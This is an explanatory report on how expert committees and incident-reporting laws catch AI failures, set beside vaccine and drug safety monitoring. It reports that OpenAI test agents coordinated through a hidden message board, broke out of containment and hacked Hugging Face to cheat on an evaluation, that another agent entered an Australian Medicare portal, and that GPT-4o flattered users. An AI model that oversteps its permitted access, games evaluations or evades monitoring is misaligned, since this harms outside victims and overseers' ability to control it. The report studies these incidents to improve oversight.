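The panel returned to the subject on 21 September, 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, with the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief re-examined evidence that others had collected, drawing on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

Most of the brief's striking facts were already public. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) repeats the brief's figures of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. These figures came from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside investigation that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published on 26 August 2026. Two of the three worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy.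 They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

OpenAI restricted what the investigators looked at. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, though Wijk and colleagues give their scope as 26 June to 13 July. Under either account, the scope did not include why nobody had acted on the signs in May. An expert panel that relies on such an investigation will have the same gaps in its evidence.

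The brief's own contribution was mainly interpretation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It distinguished what had happened at OpenAI from what more capable agents might do later, and compared the case with other research on how agents come to pursue unintended goals. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control.

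The panel also treated the incident as a problem for governments. It noted that AI failures can spread from one country to another, and that each company or government sees too few incidents to spot all the new patterns alone. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity deal with similar dangers, but presented their approaches as options and made no recommendations.

This was useful, because diplomats are unlikely to read a 37-page technical report and a 91-page investigation. They may also trust 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly more than a company explaining its own accident or three investigators it invited. But governments that wanted advice on what to do next got only a survey of possibilities.

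The panel published 67 days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after the disclosure, and the two detailed reports appeared 41 days after it. If the panel needed those reports, it was responsible for only the last 26 days of the delay, which is quick for a committee of 40.

The panel could still have published something shorter earlier, such as a two-page note in August telling governments what to ask. OpenAI had already described the message board in a public talk on 5 August. But if the panel had written in early August, it might have repeated the claim that monitoring had missed everything. By waiting, it could use a more accurate account of why OpenAI had failed to act.

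Because of the delay, the panel's interpretation was not available before OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. OpenAI had held Astra back while it reconsidered its safety practices. One of the models that broke into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July belonged to the same family. The outside investigators published eight days before Astra's release, and the panel published 18 days after it, though the panel does not advise on releases.

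A much simpler system was faster at just recording that the incident had happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an incident monitor that has an entry dated 21 July, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), with a summary written by AI. The entry appeared on the day OpenAI disclosed the incident, two months before the brief.

### The Medicare portal

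The Hugging Face breach also brought other incidents to light. Sabin reports that in the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real systems during tests. OpenAI staff searched earlier training and test activity and found in mid-August that an agent had entered Australian government systems on 18 June.

One of these was a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. This went undetected for about eight weeks, and it might have gone undetected for far longer if Hugging Face had not given OpenAI a reason to look.

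OpenAI then waited almost four weeks to tell the Australian government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) describes a five-paragraph email that the company sent to a public inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, and later said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay more bluntly, as quoted in the title of Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

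The government also caused delays. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible, checked that inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the country's signals intelligence agency, which handles cybersecurity, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also describes emails and texts that show delays in Canberra. The public learned of the breach by 24 September, 98 days after it happened.

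The UN panel had published its brief about OpenAI's agents three days earlier. By then, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for more than a month, and Services Australia had known for ten days. The breach would have been strong evidence for the panel's point that AI failures cross borders, but the panel's summary of the brief does not mention it, most likely because nobody had told the panel.

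An advisory council would have been very unlikely to find an agent's visit to a statistics page. But it could have decided, months before any breach, how soon OpenAI should warn the victim if its agents broke into another organisation. That decision requires judgement because an early warning may be wrong, while a late one leaves the victim exposed. A legal duty to report would settle the question more firmly.

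### The GPT-4o update

Experts came closest to noticing first in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update began reaching users on 24 April and made the model excessively flattering. It praised poor ideas, reinforced people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive plans.

In a review published on 2 May, OpenAI said that before launch, some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. The company's standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and none of the launch checks tested for flattery. OpenAI launched the version anyway, and later called this the wrong decision.

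ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, and many posted examples of the flattery online. On 27 April, three days after the rollout began, Sam Altman acknowledged the problem publicly. The company changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's well-being council did not exist yet, and a quarterly council would probably have met long after the update was withdrawn. A few experts trying the model for an afternoon before launch were potentially far more useful. They raised concerns early enough to affect the launch, but OpenAI gave more weight to favourable metrics. It later promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

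The testers' warning is easy to overrate because OpenAI has not said how often testers felt that something was off about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they had such doubts about every second update, stopping each time would have caused many pointless delays. Still, the review makes a good case for asking doubtful testers what bothers them and designing a quick test for it.

### Deaths that came to light through families

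Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company on 22 October, 237 days later. Character.AI announced new protections for young users around the same time, and a year later said it would end open-ended chats for under-18s.

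Adam Raine's parents learned what he had been discussing with ChatGPT when they looked through his phone after his death on 11 April 2025. They sued OpenAI 137 days later. According to their complaint, OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the figure is right, the software detected the danger before his family did, but no person intervened.

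Lawsuits are a poor way to find such problems. They reveal only cases in which a family finds the conversations, connects them to the death and is willing to go to court. They can also take months to prepare. A lawsuit concerns one person, so nobody can use it to estimate how common the danger is.

In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued it, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate does not show that ChatGPT caused their distress, but a group of psychologists would need this kind of figure to give useful advice, and only OpenAI could produce it.

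### Images that everyone could see

From late December 2025, people on the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results as public replies. Victims and other users complained, journalists reported on the abuse around the New Year, and regulators in several countries soon demanded explanations.

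Noticing the problem can't have been the main difficulty, because X's staff could see Grok's sexualised images along with everyone else. On 9 January 2026 the company limited image generation in Grok's replies on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced broader technical restrictions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

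Each day of delay could have meant hundreds of thousands of images. A committee would have had to act within hours to make much difference, and by then its advice would have been obvious. Expert advice would have been more useful earlier, when xAI was deciding whether to let people edit photographs of strangers.

### Who had warned beforehand

Experts did much better at predicting kinds of problem than at noticing individual cases. The closest prediction came on 20 February 2026, 77 days before the agent's attempt of 8 May. At a session on the *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio described a growing risk from autonomous agents that work for long periods, can get credentials and internet access, and interact with each other. His description, which Digital Watch summarised at the time, closely matches what happened at OpenAI.

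The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published earlier that month, had also warned that models increasingly exploited loopholes in evaluations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. The company had already studied this kind of cheating for about a decade, so the report deserves credit for identifying a growing problem but not for discovering it.

Expert committees deserve less credit in the other cases. Researchers at Anthropic had measured flattery in chatbots by 2023, well before the GPT-4o update. That same year, a Belgian widow said a chatbot had encouraged her husband's suicide. In June 2025, an expert panel of the American Psychological Association advised that young people needed protection in their relationships with chatbots, more than seven months after Garcia sued.

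Warnings about Grok were early and specific. Consumer and child-safety groups warned the authorities in 2025 that xAI was close to releasing a flood of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, also covered such images, which took little foresight because they were already common. The groups, however, identified the company that should act.

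The UN panel's general report of July 2026 covered sexual deepfakes, according to UN News, and over-agreeable chatbots, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. By then, the cases in the table had already made both problems public.

Published warnings can easily look better in hindsight than they were. A report that lists fifty risks will include almost anything that later goes wrong, and readers tend to forget the risks that didn't happen. Bengio's warning deserves more credit than most because he picked out a particular combination of features as important, but OpenAI could not have used it to decide which test to stop or when.

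Such a warning has to become an instruction for the people on duty to be useful on a given day. OpenAI now plans to set fixed triggers for raising an internal alarm, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It could have written that rule after Bengio's remarks in February. Staff who found the message board on 27 June would then have had to report it to someone more senior, two weeks before the break-in began.

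### What six failures can prove

The table contains only failures that became public, so it is not evidence that expert committees are bad at noticing problems. If a committee persuades a company to fix a fault before launch, there is no lawsuit or breach to record. Suppose there were 100 serious faults and committees caught 60 of them before release. A list of the other 40 would contain no committee successes, just as a list of all 100 would if committees had caught none.

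OpenAI's well-being council opposed ChatGPT's adult mode, which the company later shelved. Nobody can count the people the feature might have hurt, and the public learned of the council's objection only through a newspaper. Other objections may remain confidential, and nobody outside the companies can say how many.

Six cases are also too few to estimate reliably how often standing committees notice failures first. If they were first in 39% of all public failures, a random sample of six would include no such case about 5% of the time. This sample is far from random, since four of the six cases concern OpenAI, partly because it has so many users and partly because it published an unusually detailed account of the Hugging Face breach. The Medicare breach is not independent evidence, because OpenAI found it by following up on the Hugging Face breach.

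Another problem is that most of the bodies were never asked to detect anything. The UN panel's job is to assess research, and OpenAI's well-being council was formed only after three of the six cases had become public. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a better test, because it oversees the company's safety practices and existed throughout the Hugging Face incident. The technical report lists it among the bodies that reviewed the investigation and the repairs, but does not mention it when describing how OpenAI detected the problem. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the committee about the signs in May and June.

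Committees' later access to early signs is a stronger reason not to rely on them for detection than the count in the table. The first signs appeared in security alerts, private conversations, testers' impressions and users' posts. Company staff, and sometimes the public, had these weeks or months before anyone thought of preparing them for a committee. That would be true even if the table omitted many problems that committees prevented. People with full access also missed important signs, so access alone does not solve the problem.

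A company could test whether outside experts would have done better. It could mix the observations of 26 May and the alert of 27 June with a few dozen harmless alerts from the same weeks, remove anything that reveals the outcome, and show the set to experts who do not know the case in detail. If the experts picked out the messages between agents without also flagging most of the harmless alerts, the company would have good reason to consult them when its own staff are unsure.

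## How medicine combines periodic committees with constant surveillance

Medicine also relies on part-time experts who meet periodically, and it has had decades to work out how to protect patients between meetings. In a clinical trial, the experts agree in advance how bad the results must be for them to intervene. Once a drug or vaccine is in general use, full-time staff watch for signs of harm and call the experts when they find any.

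### Committees that watch a clinical trial

In many trials neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new treatment, so they may be slow to notice if it is killing people. Researchers therefore appoint a data monitoring committee, a few outsiders who can see the results for each group while the trial is running. The committee in *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a Ugandan study of blood transfusions for people with cancer, had three members: a haematologist, an expert in study methods and a biostatistician.

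The timing of the main reviews often depends on how much data has come in. The Ugandan committee planned one review when half of the information was in and another at three quarters. If patients join a trial twice as fast, its committee reviews the data twice as soon. A quarterly AI council meets every 90 days, however many models have been released.

Each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false alarm. Researchers usually call a difference between two groups significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. So if a treatment has no effect, a single look at the end of a trial has a 5% chance of wrongly suggesting that it does, and a look halfway through adds another opportunity for error. In simulations of experiments that compare two versions of an online product, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found a false-alarm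 rate above 8% with two looks and above 11% with four. Two looks less than double the rate because the second includes the data from the first.

The usual correction is a group-sequential boundary, a set of limits that are stricter at early looks. The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published one of the best-known versions in 1979. *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* uses their version for two looks, one halfway through and one at the end. The trial tests whether treating symptomless thrush in pregnancy prevents premature birth. At the halfway look, the difference must be large enough that chance would produce it only 0.31% of the time. At the end, the limit is 4.97%. Together, the two limits keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

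For example, suppose a trial has two equal groups and its committee reviews the results after 50 deaths and again after 100. If the treatment makes no difference, each death is equally likely to occur in either group. The table shows how uneven the split must be to cross each limit.

| | Ordinary 5% limit at both looks | O'Brien–Fleming limits |
|---|---|---|
| After 50 deaths | 33 to 17 | 36 to 14 |
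| After 100 deaths | 61 to 39 | 61 to 39 |

The correction makes a large difference at the start of the trial and almost none at the end. It also requires few extra participants. In the simulations, adding one early look raised the maximum from 500 per group to at most 519. But a split of 34 to 16 would no longer stop the trial, so if the treatment is harmful, more patients will die before the second look.

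Committees can use their judgement in such cases. In *The NICU Antibiotics and Outcomes (NANO) trial*, which tests routine antibiotics for premature babies, the monitoring board may also recommend stopping the trial because of unexpected safety problems. The board can only recommend this, as in the thrush trial, where a steering group makes the final decision. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial plans, researchers should state beforehand who will see the early results and who can end the trial.

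A fixed limit saves time because the members have already agreed what counts as enough evidence. As far as outsiders know, OpenAI and its well-being council had no such agreement about adult mode, so the council could object without triggering any action.

### Two vaccines and a reporting system

Trials are too small to reveal rare harms, so the United States also collects reports on vaccines in general use. Doctors, manufacturers and patients send these reports to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA runs with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. If the reports look worrying, CDC can consult its Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a group of outside experts that recommends which vaccines people should get.

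The table compares two vaccines that CDC paused with rofecoxib, a painkiller that stayed on sale for years after the first warning.

| | Rotavirus vaccine | Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine | Rofecoxib (Vioxx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Licensed 31 August 1998 | First doses 2 March 2021 | Approved 20 May 1999 |
| First signal | 18 December 1998 | 19 March 2021 | June 2000 |
| Evidence at that point or at the pause | 15 cases, about 1.5 million doses | 6 cases, 6.86 million doses | Heart attacks in 0.5% of patients, against 0.1% on another drug |
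| Pause | 16 July 1999, after 210 days | 13 April 2021, after 25 days | None |
| Advisory committee | Voted 22 October 1999, 98 days after the pause | Voted 23 April 2021, 10 days after the pause | Reviewed the evidence in February 2001 |
| Outcome | Withdrawn | Use resumed with a warning | Withdrawn September 2004 |

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield protected infants against a common cause of severe diarrhoea. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it, compared with one of 4,633 who had not received the vaccine. That difference could easily have been due to chance. But the manufacturer listed the condition on the label, the committee asked for monitoring, and officials created a search term for it in the reporting system, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*.

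By 2 June 1999 the system had received ten reports of intussusception after rotavirus vaccination, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* recounts that the agency alerted the committee on 17 June and recommended a pause 29 days later.

The number of reports was not alarming in itself. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, which announced the pause, used New York hospital records to estimate a normal rate of 51 cases per 100,000 infants a year. The first week after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life, so chance alone would produce about 15 cases within a week of vaccination, more than the 11 reported to the system.

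CDC acted anyway, because doctors do not report every case and two other sources also suggested a risk. Among infants in a Californian health plan, the rate in the week after vaccination was almost six times the rate in unvaccinated infants, though this was based on a single case. Minnesota had found five cases in vaccinated infants, all within two weeks of a dose. Neither result was statistically significant, but the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting for better evidence would do little harm.

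A later study confirmed the suspicion, finding that infants were 37 times more likely to develop the condition three to seven days after their first dose than infants who had not had the vaccine. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* reports that the committee withdrew its recommendation in October. Its 98 days of deliberation caused no further cases because the pause was already in force.

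But the decision had a downside elsewhere. Bhan and Green (2011) point out in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost* that rotavirus was killing about half a million young children a year in Africa and Asia, and that the vaccine might have prevented most of those deaths. The CDC noted that its committee's decision might not suit such countries, but by then the manufacturer had withdrawn the vaccine.

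### Six cases in 6.86 million doses

European regulators' investigation of rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine gave CDC a warning about the similar Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Some patients had a very unusual combination of clots in the veins that drain the brain and a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot. CDC's briefing for doctors, *Johnson and Johnson Janssen COVID-19 Vaccine and Cerebral Venous Sinus Thrombosis* (2021), explained that staff were checking new reports for this combination before routine processing. They sometimes contacted hospitals for records almost at once.

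By 12 April they had confirmed six cases, all in women aged 18 to 48. Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, compared this with what chance would produce. Women aged 20 to 50 had received about 1.4 million doses. He assumed that each woman had been at risk for half of the 41 days since vaccination began, or 5.6% of a year. At the highest estimate of the normal rate, 2 cases per 100,000 people a year, the expected number was:

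1,402,712 × 0.056 × 2/100,000 ≈ 1.6

Six cases were almost four times that number and about 15 times the lowest estimate. The true excess was probably larger, because the normal rate included patients with ordinary platelet counts. The CDC had received no reports of the combination after 182 million doses of the other two COVID-19 vaccines.

CDC and the FDA recommended a pause on 13 April, and the committee met the next day. It could meet that quickly partly because one of its working groups had met every week since April 2020 and already knew the vaccines well. By the time the committee voted on 23 April, staff had confirmed 15 cases after 7.98 million doses.

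Staff could count the clotting cases, but the committee had to weigh them against the illness that the vaccine prevented. MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, give the estimates it used. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, the committee expected seven clotting cases, 297 fewer hospital admissions and six fewer deaths from COVID-19. For every million given to women aged 50 and over, it expected one clotting case and 394 fewer deaths. The committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, and the members who voted against wanted a stronger warning for younger women.

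The six cases were a small part of the harm. *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* later reported 39 cases of the clotting syndrome among people who had received the vaccine before the pause. In December 2021 the committee went further and recommended the other vaccines over this one, which suggests that the four dissenters had a point.

### Four years with rofecoxib

Merck's painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, stayed on sale despite an early warning and an expert review. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports heart attacks in 0.5% of those taking rofecoxib and 0.1% of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib was causing heart attacks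 or naproxen was preventing them. The researchers favoured the second explanation.

The FDA's Arthritis Advisory Committee reviewed the evidence in February 2001, about eight months after the VIGOR results arrived. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* criticises the committee for taking almost two years to meet on the subject, but that period seems to start at the drug's approval.

The label carried a warning starting in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with rofecoxib than with placebo. The withdrawal came 51 months after the FDA received VIGOR, and an immediate committee meeting would have shortened that by at most eight months. The bigger problem was that nobody had a deadline for settling which explanation was right, and sales continued in the meantime. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*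 reports that scientists urged the FDA to request more safety trials, but the agency required only precautions on the label.

Individual reports were little help, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and a doctor has no reason to blame a painkiller. Finding the risk required comparing people who took the drug with people who did not. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, tried this afterwards with British family doctors' records. One method compared patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with their use in earlier months. It showed a clear risk using only the first two years of data, which ended more than three years before the drug was withdrawn.

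That result is probably too favourable. The use of a new drug grows quickly, so patients are more likely to be taking it in later months whether or not it harms them. With this method, that growth can look like a risk. The study's other method, which compared patients with similar people over the same period, needed three years of data. The researchers also knew which drug and which harm to look for. Even so, three years would have been much better than more than five.

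### How often the FDA asks, and how often it listens

The FDA usually follows its advisory committees, though it is not bound to. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes that could be compared with them. It eventually approved 97% of the new drugs that committees supported and a third of those they opposed. Many approvals in the second group came years after the vote, when new evidence may have been available.

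This does not prove that the committees changed the FDA's decisions, because they may have recommended what the agency already planned to do, or the agency may have chosen its questions to get a particular answer. But it is a much better record than an AI council can show, since a company's decisions and its council's advice are seldom both public.

The FDA has also been asking for advice less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. They suggest that the effort of preparing meetings may be one reason. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* interprets the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. Even an influential committee is of little use on questions it is never asked, and the FDA's digital health committee also meets only when the agency calls it.

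Only 28 of the 409 meetings voted on safety measures for drugs already on sale. Most of the rest concerned approvals, so even drug committees spend little of their time on harms that emerge after approval.

When the FDA does call a committee, it often adds specialists for that meeting. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings. Small AI councils could fill gaps in their expertise in the same simple way.

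### Why the vaccine pauses were quick

Agency staff, not the vaccine committee, detected both problems. They had a steady supply of reports and knew which condition to look for. Their agencies recommended both pauses without waiting for the committee to vote. The pauses reduced the number of people exposed to the suspected harm, so the committee had time to think.

Waiting ten more days for the vote before pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine would have meant about 1.6 million more doses at the previous average rate. If those recipients had faced the same risk as earlier ones, about nine more people would have developed clots. The pause also gave the CDC a chance to tell doctors not to treat these clots with heparin, a common blood thinner that four of the first six patients had received.

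The pause also had drawbacks. In a survey that MacNeil and colleagues cite, willingness to take the vaccine fell from 49% to 19% within about a week. The committee concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks in every group it considered. A pause is easier to justify when people have an alternative, as most Americans did by April 2021.

Fixed numerical thresholds mattered less for vaccines than for trials. No rule required CDC to act at 15 cases or at six, and under a strict rule based on the expected number of rotavirus reports, it would have waited. Officials had decided beforehand which condition to search for and how to estimate its normal rate, but they then had to judge how far to trust incomplete reports. A threshold works best when the data are nearly complete, as they are in a well-run trial.

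### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

RotaShield stayed the same from December 1998 to July 1999, so CDC could add up seven months of reports. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's chat model about once every 34 days between February and October 2026. If Wyeth had changed its vaccine that often, the 15 reports would have been spread over about six versions, with two or three for each. Some AI faults persist across versions, and investigators could pool reports of them, but they would first have to show that the reports described the same fault.

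Medicine also has better ways to confirm that a harm occurred. X-rays or similar images confirmed all of the first 15 rotavirus cases. *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine* (Shay, Gee and colleagues, 2021) describes how staff code reports in a standard medical vocabulary and request records for the serious ones. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, staff had confirmed only four, with four more under review. Without those checks, the vaccine's risk of anaphylaxis would have looked much higher than it was.

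No scan can show whether someone depends too much on a chatbot, and experts who read the same conversations may disagree. They could still agree on a working definition and revise it later. The CDC did this during the 2021 pause, when it widened its search from clots in the brain to a newly defined syndrome that included clots elsewhere.

Exposure is also harder for outsiders to measure with chatbots than with vaccines. CDC knew roughly how many doses people had received and could estimate how many cases to expect by chance. Companies know how many people use their chatbots, but outsiders seldom get the detailed figures, and one person may have a single conversation while another has thousands. Among a billion ChatGPT users, the world average suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year would mean about 90,000 suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, so investigators would learn very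 little about its effect by counting deaths among users. This problem is much more like the one with rofecoxib than the one with RotaShield, and it calls for the same solution, which is to compare similar people with different exposure.

Some AI failures can be recognized without such statistics. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, one confirmed case was enough to show a problem, because the normal rate at which a company's own test agents commit such break-ins should be zero. For failures like this, AI companies could copy the vaccine system's staffing and power to pause without copying its calculations.

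The greatest obstacle may be access to information. Vaccine reports go to public agencies, which can ask hospitals for records and publish what they find. An AI council usually sees only what the company chooses to show it, and that company would have to pause a product it sells.

AI companies have one advantage over drug makers. They can give a new version to a random sample of users and keep everyone else on the old one, which is in effect a clinical trial, and they can restore the old version within hours. A three-person monitoring committee could review such a test at fixed points, using limits agreed beforehand. But it could apply those limits only to what the company measured, and OpenAI had not tested the GPT-4o update for flattery. Its expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about the update, a warning about as weak as the five cases in the RotaShield trials. Those cases did not stop the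 vaccine's launch, but because of them officials knew what to look for from the first day.

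## Incident reporting

In 1999, the CDC could pause the rotavirus vaccine because doctors had a system for reporting cases of bowel blockage. In AI incident reporting, developers, users or third parties report harm or near misses, either voluntarily or because they are required to. These reports could give expert committees the new information they lack between meetings. Mandatory reporting for general-purpose AI is new. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the European Union had adopted it by July 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

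### From event to action

Before an incident can be reported, somebody has to notice it and decide that it qualifies. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff noticed that agents were passing notes to one another, but saw no reason to stop the test. Evidence can disappear in the meantime. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, warns that information about an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company becomes aware of it. Companies therefore have to keep the relevant records before anything goes wrong.

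Next, somebody has to send the report to people who will read it promptly. OpenAI emailed its account of the Medicare breach to a public inbox that Australian staff checked only once a day.

The recipient's staff then sort the reports and group those that describe the same fault. One parent may write that a chatbot gave the wrong dose, another that a child fell ill, and a third may name the app but not the model behind it. California's law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved a company's internal use of a model. New York's list is the same, and neither includes the model's version, which staff would need to tell whether the three reports describe the same fault.

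Staff can also miss a pattern when similar reports go to different offices. If ten reports are split evenly among five offices, and each office waits for three before investigating, none will investigate.

Finally, someone with the power to act has to issue a warning or an order. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, a national authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report. New York's office must review developers' reports and may pass them to other agencies, but it cannot order a product off the market under the law's reporting provisions.

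An incident leads to action only if six steps all work: noticing it, deciding to report it, filing the report, sorting the report, seeing the pattern and acting on it. If each step works 80% of the time, only about 26% of incidents lead to action.

### The legal duties in December 2026

The table sets out four sets of rules. Illinois's law uses the same definition of an incident as California's and New York's.

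| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | Signatories with the most advanced general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Much the same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Same as California |
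| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Who receives it | Authority of the country where it happened; the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
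| What is published | Nothing required | Nothing required | Anonymised yearly report from 2027 | Anonymised yearly report from 2028 |
| Status | No practical effect before 2 December 2027 | In use | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |

The start date of Article 73 is easy to get wrong because the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems without rewording the article itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July 2026, moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Until the rules take effect, Article 73 will apply to practically nobody. The copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* still gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from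 Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates as the start of the reporting duty itself.

Article 73 also requires a company investigating an incident to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A company that wants to withdraw a faulty update at once would be wise to keep an exact copy of it.

The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", whether or not they sign the voluntary code of practice that spells out this duty. Signatories accept fixed deadlines and must supply far more information than the American laws require. Their first report covers the chain of events, the harm and the company's response. They must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

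The American laws are mainly about catastrophes. In the text of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon or an unsupervised cyberattack;
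- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A teenager's suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot would not ordinarily fit any of these. OpenAI's well-being council could therefore learn very little about its subject from such reports, even if it were allowed to read them.

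Outsiders will also see little, because both states exempt the incident reports from public records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), California will share their contents with the governor and legislators, possibly with trade secrets removed. If incidents are spread evenly over a year, they will be about six months old on average when the year ends, and older by the time the state has written its yearly report. A committee that relied on the yearly reports would therefore be further behind than one that followed the news.

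New York's office will receive information about unreleased models more often. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the state opened its portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. Both states also let members of the public report incidents.

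### Would the Hugging Face breach have counted?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit any of the first three kinds of incident in the American laws. It fits the fourth only if it meets all of that kind's conditions.

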